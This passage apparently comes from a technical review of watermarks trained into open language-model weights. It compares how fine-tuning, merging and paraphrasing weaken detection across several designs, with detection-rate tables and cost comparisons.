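Fine-tuning also weakens watermarks in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) trained a watermark into a few of those sub-networks. At a 1% false positive rate, detection averaged 92.5% across eight models before fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, it was between 60% and 66%.

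### The mark fades most in the kind of text the user trained on

At first glance, fine-tuning on a narrow subject seems to weaken the watermark less than fine-tuning on web text. Gloaguen and colleagues trained their watermarked models on OpenMathInstruct, a collection of math problems with solutions, and then tested them on news articles as before. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning, the detector found the distilled watermark in 55% of texts, compared with 22% after the same number of steps on web text. When they trained on the math problems with LoRA instead, it found the watermark in 99%.

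But someone who trains a model on math will probably use it for math. When Gloaguen and colleagues ran the detector on the models' answers to school math problems, none of the watermarks proved durable. The training had replaced the models' patterns of mathematical writing but left more of their other patterns intact, including the bias toward green tokens. Testing only general text can therefore make a watermark seem much more durable than it would be in use.

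Later work confirms this with more samples and a stricter threshold. Scharff and colleagues distilled a green-list mark into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on German, math or French data. These are the detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, from 500 prompts each:

| Fine-tuned on | English text | German text | Math answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| German | 35% | 14% | 25% |
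| math | 35% | 41% | 21% |
| French | 52% | 42% | 21% |

The German and math models each kept the least of the watermark in the kind of text they were trained on, but they also lost much of it elsewhere. The watermark is weak in math answers in every row, perhaps because a correct solution leaves little choice of words. Scharff and colleagues suspect that math training weakens it further by making the model's next-token predictions more certain.

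Merging such models doesn't restore the watermark. An equal SLERP merge of the German and math models had a detection rate of 35% in English, the same as each parent, and only 8% in math.

Instruction tuning, the usual way to turn a raw model into an assistant, has the same effect. In *OpenStamp*'s tests on Llama 2 7B, after LoRA training on instructions and answers, the distilled mark was still detectable in 95% of news continuations but in only 9% of answers to new instructions. For GaussMark, the figures were 78% and 30%. The bias watermark did best, at 97% and 71%, but LoRA again did not change the output layer.

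The effect of further training on a watermark depends on the language as well as the subject. Xu and colleagues distilled a watermark into a model in several languages and then trained it further in only one. The watermark faded most in that language and persisted to varying degrees in the others. They suggest that a developer could hide a watermark in a language few people train on. This might help show that a stolen model is a copy, but it wouldn't help identify English text.

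### Does more watermark training help?

Gloaguen and colleagues tried two ways of making the distilled mark last. The first was to keep it out of the weights that fine-tuning changes to remove it. They distilled the mark into Llama 2, fine-tuned the model on web text until the mark was gone, and compared both versions with the original. They then started again and distilled the mark only into weights that had moved further from their original values in the marked version than in the fine-tuned one. Detection after an equal merge rose from 50% to 59%, which could be chance with 100 texts. After full fine-tuning on web text, detection was 34% at 500 steps and 22% at 2,500, practically the same as without the restriction. The restriction probably made little difference because fine-tuning can offset a mark by changing other weights, as it did with the bias watermark.

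The second was to train on far more watermarked data. This takes a lot of compute, so they used GPT-2, a much smaller and older architecture. They gave one model the standard short distillation. (The paper puts this at about 40 million tokens, but the number of steps in its appendix implies around 150 million.) They distilled the mark into a second, already trained model using about 9 billion tokens. They trained a third model from random weights, also on about 9 billion tokens, so it was never trained on unmarked probabilities. The table shows detection rates in general text at a 1% false positive rate, from 1,000 texts per setting.

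| Fine-tuning afterwards | Short distillation | Long, from a trained model | Long, from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| web text, 500 steps | 74% | 90% | 89% |
| web text, 2,500 steps | 47% | 63% | 57% |
| math, 500 steps | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| math, 2,500 steps | 48% | 81% | 91% |

Longer distillation clearly helped the watermark survive further training, especially on math. The model distilled from random weights kept the most of its watermark after math training. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that because this model had learned only from marked text, it had no unmarked way of writing general text when it learned unmarked math. But they tested it only on general text, so the result doesn't show that its math answers stayed marked. After training on web text, the same model kept slightly less of its watermark than the one distilled from already trained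 weights.

Extra training also helps only up to a point. In a further experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled the watermark into a trained GPT-2 for different lengths of time. The watermark was more durable after 20,000 steps, or about 1.4 billion tokens, than after the standard 2,500. It was also up to ten percentage points more durable than after longer training, and the results hardly changed beyond 80,000 steps.

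A small model is useful for comparing training methods because researchers can train it from scratch several times, but it is a much weaker guide to how long a watermark would last in a large model. After 2,500 steps of training on web text, the short-distilled GPT-2 still had a detection rate of 73% at a 5% false positive rate, while Llama 2 7B with the same kind of watermark had 22%. If larger models generally lose their watermarks this much faster, the gains from longer distillation could be much smaller in the models people use.

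## Can a watermark be designed to last longer?

Newer watermarks survive more merging and fine-tuning than the 2025 baselines did, but all designs so far still fade when someone trains the model for long enough. The papers use different models, amounts of training and false positive rates, so a higher detection rate in one paper doesn't mean its watermark is better.

### Training the marking rule with the model

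In ordinary distillation, the developer fixes the green-list rule in advance and the model learns it imperfectly, but the detector still tests for the original rule. When Xue and colleagues distilled a weak green-list mark (δ = 1) into Llama 3 8B, the detector's AUC was 0.84 on the model's text, compared with 0.99 on the teacher's. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

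OpenMark, which first appeared in 2025 under the name PRO, trains the watermarking rule and the model together. The rule is a small neural network that takes a numerical summary of the ten preceding words and gives every token in the vocabulary a score between −1 and 1. The summary comes from a separate embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning. The developer multiplies the scores by a strength δ, adds them to the original model's logits, and trains the released model to match the result. The same loss also trains the rule, so it shifts towards patterns the model can learn.

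Without constraints, this process would tend towards a rule that scores every token zero, because that rule is the easiest to imitate. Xue and colleagues add penalties that push scores away from zero, keep them balanced across the vocabulary, and stop the rule from favouring the same tokens everywhere. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text. Watermarked text has a higher average because the model picks high-scoring tokens more often.

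A model can learn a neural network's rule based on ten words, even though Gu and colleagues' student models failed to learn green lists based on two tokens. The neural network tends to give similar passages similar scores, so the model can generalise from the passages it has seen, whereas the hash function behind a green list produces an unrelated list whenever one token changes. Compared with fixing the neural rule in advance, joint training raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 86% to 92% and lowered perplexity from 4.6 to 4.2.

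The second part of OpenMark tries to protect the mark from later changes to the weights. Fine-tuning a marked model on text that carried the mark preserved it, while fine-tuning on ordinary text wiped out most of the signal. Xue and colleagues therefore generate text with the scores reversed, so that it favours exactly the wrong tokens, and use it to estimate which change to the weights would erase the mark fastest. The released model's training minimises

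$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + \beta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}}\Big(\theta - \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big)\Big].$$

The first term is the distillation loss. The second loss, marked "anti", measures how far the model is from imitating a teacher with reversed scores, and g is its gradient. The bracket is the progress that one small step of size ρ would make towards imitating that teacher, and β sets how much it counts. Keeping the bracket small makes the mark harder to undo in that direction. Real fine-tuning does push the weights that way. After math training, their change lined up with the estimated direction 160 to 440 times as closely as a random change would.

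The table gives detection rates for Llama 3 8B. The "earlier" columns show the best result among three distilled watermarks. Xue and colleagues confined one of the three to stable weights, as Gloaguen and colleagues had done.

| Change to the marked model | OpenMark, 5% false positives | Earlier, 5% | OpenMark, 1% false positives | Earlier, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 96% | 92% | 84% |
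| equal merge with the original | 57% | 34% | 28% | 14% |
| math fine-tuning, 300 steps | 70% | 48% | 43% | 22% |
| math fine-tuning, 1,500 steps | 37% | 23% | 17% | 8% |
| code fine-tuning, 300 steps | 71% | 65% | 43% | 41% |
| code fine-tuning, 1,500 steps | 39% | 30% | 17% | 12% |

OpenMark leads in every row, but at the stricter threshold it misses five out of six texts after 1,500 steps. The test texts were all continuations of web pages, even for the models trained on math or code. Detection could well be lower in math answers and programs, because a mark usually fades most in the kind of text a user trains on.

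OpenMark's lead also depends on the training data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, its detection rate at 1% false positives was 54% at 300 steps and 17% at 1,500. The best earlier method's rates were about 53% and 15%, calculated from the relative improvements that Xue and colleagues report. Compressing the weights to 8 bits with one common method also reduced OpenMark's detection rate, from 92% to 77%, while the mark confined to stable weights stayed at 84%.

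Xue and colleagues tried updating the detector by retraining the scoring network to fit each modified model, but this recovered few of the lost texts. Detection at 1% false positives rose only from 17% to 29% for the model given the longer math training, and from 28% to 34% for the merged model, because most of the signal had gone from the text.

More training data helped the watermark survive long fine-tuning more than the new method did. OpenMark's standard training uses 64 million tokens. Increasing this to 160 million raised detection after 1,500 steps of math fine-tuning from 37% to 72%, at a 5% false positive rate. The gain after an equal merge was smaller, from 57% to 69%. But perplexity also rose, from 4.2 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model. Earlier methods might have gained as much from the extra data, but the experiment didn't test them with it.

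### Rehearsing the merge

Merging is easier to prepare for than fine-tuning, because a developer can carry out a merge in a single line of arithmetic. Scharff and colleagues do this at every step of distillation, in a method they call Merge-Adversarial Training. The marked model starts as a copy of the original. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of text, compute the original model's next-token probabilities, and apply the green-list boost to the 100 most likely tokens at each position.
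2. Draw a mixing weight α at random between 0.1 and 1.
3. Build a temporary merged model with weights θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀, where θ is the marked model and θ₀ the original.
4. Compute the distillation loss between the boosted probabilities and those of the merged model.
5. Work out how changes to θ would lower that loss, and update θ accordingly. The original stays as it was.

When α is 0.5, the merged model contains only half of the marked model's changes, but the loss still trains it to produce the full watermark. If a network's output changed in proportion to its weights, half the changes would give about half the boost, and no single set of weights could meet this target at every value of α. The method works because the relationship isn't proportional, so training can find changes that have most of their effect at half strength.

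The clearest evidence comes from a version of Scott Aaronson's watermark. After ordinary distillation into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an equal merge with the original reduced detection from 88% to about 7%. With merge training, detection was 85% before the merge and about 88% after it. (These and the other rates for this method are at a 1% false positive rate.)

Varying α was essential. When Scharff and colleagues fixed it at 0.3 throughout a trial on a 1-billion-parameter model, the watermark was weaker at every merge ratio they tested, including 0.3, and perplexity rose from 6.3 to 9.4.

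The main tests mimic what users might do with a released model. Scharff and colleagues merged the German and math versions of the marked Llama in equal parts. The table compares detection of two green-list marks, one from ordinary distillation and one from merge training.

| Merging method | English: ordinary / merge-trained | German: ordinary / merge-trained | Math answers: ordinary / merge-trained |
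|---|---|---|---|
| plain average | 33% / 47% | 26% / 73% | 5% / 42% |
| SLERP | 35% / 47% | 22% / 70% | 8% / 53% |
| TIES | 30% / 49% | 54% / 78% | 11% / 33% |

The protection carries over to other merging methods, even though training used only the plain average. Scharff and colleagues report an average gain of 25 percentage points across the SLERP merges they tested, with a maximum of 51.

With merge training, the merged model had a stronger watermark than either of its parents. In German, the detection rates were 17% and 40% for the parents and 70% for their SLERP merge. This is probably because each parent's fine-tuning had moved its weights away from the watermarked model in a different direction. Averaging halves both movements and brings the weights closer to the watermarked model, where a merge-trained watermark is strong.

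The gains persisted through chains of merges. In one chain, the math model was merged with the marked release, and the result was then merged with another fine-tuned model, using TIES both times. Detection was 42% in English and 40% in German, compared with 32% and 10% for the ordinary mark. The method also helped on Qwen 2.5 3B without retuning, but by less. After an equal merge with the original model, detection was 45% instead of 27%. When the original made up 70% of the merge, detection was only 14%, compared with 9%.

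Merge training does almost nothing to protect a watermark from fine-tuning. Before any merging, German training cut detection of the merge-trained watermark from 99% to 17% in German text, and math training cut it from 96% to 24% in math answers. The ordinary watermark fell to 14% and 21%, and differences that small could be chance with 500 prompts. Fine-tuning would be much harder to simulate than a merge because it takes hundreds of steps on data the developer can't foresee, and OpenMark's penalty accounts for only one step.

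The watermark also lowers the model's quality, mostly because of the distillation. Perplexity in English was 3.8 for the unmarked Llama, 5.4 after ordinary distillation and 5.7 after merge training. Accuracy on school math problems fell from 85.0% to 82.5% and 81.9%, respectively.

### Green lists chosen by meaning

OpenStamp leaves almost the whole network alone and changes only the output matrix, which turns the model's last internal state into logits. That state is a list of numbers summarising the text so far. The watermark acts on it through three matrices:

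- P rearranges the numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar values.
- S turns the result into 254 weights, one for each of 254 green lists. Ideally one list gets nearly all the weight, but in practice several are partly active.
- G contains the lists, which a secret seed determines, and raises the logits of their tokens in proportion to the weights.

All three operations are linear, so the developer can multiply the matrices together beforehand and add the product, GSP, to the output matrix. The released file has the same shape as before, with no extra part for a user to delete. The favoured tokens also change with the context, which makes them harder to work out from the model's text than the fixed preferences of the bias watermark.

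Detection compares how likely the text is under the marked and original models:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

A token that the watermark makes twice as likely adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum, and a token it makes half as likely subtracts the same amount. This uses more information than counting green tokens. In *OpenStamp*'s tests on Llama 2 7B, its watermark was detected at least 99.9% of the time before any changes, at a 1% false positive rate. At similar perplexity, the bias watermark reached about 87%, and GaussMark and the distilled mark reached 45% to 55%.

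Part of that lead comes from the detector, not the mark. When the other marks were tested with the same likelihood comparison instead of their own detectors, detection at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 74% to 92% for GaussMark and from 97% to 100% for both the bias watermark and the distilled mark. Anyone who has both models can use this detector with any of these watermarks.

Choosing lists by meaning is supposed to help the watermark survive paraphrasing, because a reworded passage should produce much the same lists. After another language model had paraphrased the texts from Llama 2, OpenStamp's detector still caught 91% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. The figure was 76% without the matrix P and 72% for the bias watermark, the best of the other weight-level marks. The benefit was smaller on Mistral 7B, where OpenStamp's detector caught 79%, compared with 73% without P and 72%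 for the bias watermark.

Instruction tuning of Llama 2 left OpenStamp's detection rate at 100% for news continuations but reduced it to 70% for answers to instructions, compared with 71% for the bias watermark. On Mistral, the rates for answers were 45% for OpenStamp and 59% for the bias watermark. The tuning in these tests did not change the output layer. When LoRA training on web text changed that layer too, OpenStamp's detection rate also fell over 2,500 steps (about 60 million tokens), but it stayed higher than those of the other weight-level watermarks on both models.

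Shekhar and colleagues later measured a much steeper fall. They used LoRA to train OpenStamp models on web text for 500 steps, only about 2 million tokens, without changing the output layer. Detection fell from 95% to 29% on Llama 2 and from 85% to 12% on Mistral. They used a strict threshold and texts of 64 tokens, compared with 200 in the original tests. The AUC after training was still 0.98 for Llama 2 and 0.93 for Mistral, so most marked texts still scored above unmarked ones, and a lower threshold would have caught many more.

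They chose the strict threshold because OpenStamp has no calibrated statistical test. A developer using a green list can calculate how often unmarked text would reach a given count of green tokens. OpenStamp compares likelihoods instead, and the usual score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of news articles might therefore flag a larger or smaller share of student essays.

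Shekhar and colleagues' threshold solves this for one source of text, the original model. They add up the log ratios instead of averaging them, which gives the logarithm of

$$R(x) = \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x)}{p_{\text{original}}(x)}.$$

For text sampled from the original model, the average of R is exactly 1, because weighting each ratio by the original probability gives the marked probabilities, which sum to 1. A positive quantity with an average of 1 can reach 100 at most 1% of the time, so flagging a text only when R reaches 100 keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%. In tests on 500 texts from each original model, none were flagged. The 1% limit doesn't apply to human writing or other models' text, which make up most of what a detector would have to distinguish from marked text.

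### A stronger mark to begin with

A watermark can also last longer simply by starting from a higher level. MarkTune begins with a model carrying GaussMark, the small secret noise that Block and colleagues add to an inner matrix, and strengthens the signal by reinforcement learning. The model writes texts, the developer computes GaussMark's test statistic ψ for each, and training rewards high values:

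$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[\psi(y)] - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}}.$$

Here y is a text the model has written, and λ controls how much the quality term counts. That term measures how poorly the model predicts good human writing, or how far it is from a stronger model of the same family. Reinforcement learning usually keeps a model close to its starting point instead. In *MarkTune*'s tests, doing so gave no improvement over GaussMark, because strengthening the watermark means moving the model away from that starting point.

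At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate in news continuations rose from 71% to 98% on Llama 2 7B and from 79% to 96% on Qwen3 4B, with no increase in perplexity. GaussMark's exact control of false positives still holds because the statistic and the secret key are the same.

Under LoRA fine-tuning on web text, MarkTune's detection rate fell no faster than that of GaussMark or a distilled mark, and it was still substantial after 1,500 steps because it had started higher. A student model of the same architecture, trained to match the marked model's probabilities, kept most of the detection rate. *MarkTune* doesn't report a test in which the user's training data and the texts come from the same narrow subject, where other marks do worst.

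### Secrets and costs

All four designs depend on the original weights staying secret. They differ in what else the developer has to hide and in how much work they take.

| Design | Also secret | To embed the mark | To test a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMark | the scoring network | about 6 hours on one large GPU for an 8B model | run a small embedding model and the scoring network |
| Merge-Adversarial Training | the green-list key | about 6 hours on eight GPUs for an 8B model | count green tokens, with no model |
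| OpenStamp | the seed and the settings behind the three matrices | process 1.5 million texts and fit small matrices, without retraining the language model | run the language model and compare two output layers |
| MarkTune | the noise | one run of reinforcement learning | run the original model forwards and backwards |

Ordinary distillation took Scharff and colleagues about 4 hours on four GPUs, so merge training used roughly three times as much computing. Any of these embedding methods takes a tiny fraction of the computing a company uses to train a language model from scratch. The computing needed for detection matters more to a service that checks millions of texts, and the two designs that don't need the language model for detection have a clear advantage there.

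Giving schools or platforms copies of a detector would help people evade it, even though a detector that needs little compute would be easy to distribute. Xue and colleagues had a language model paraphrase OpenMark's texts, and the detector caught 32% at a nominal 1% false positive rate. When the attacker could use the scoring network to pick the least suspicious of eight rewrites, the detector caught 3%. A developer would therefore have to run the detector as a service and probably limit how often each person could query it.

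The service would also need different thresholds for texts of different lengths. For one OpenMark model, a threshold set on 200-token human texts wrongly flagged 0.2% of human texts of that length, but 8% of 50-token texts and 22% of 25-token texts. With a separate threshold for each length, false positive rates were about 1% or lower, and detection rates were 94% at 100 tokens, 72% at 50 and 30% at 25.
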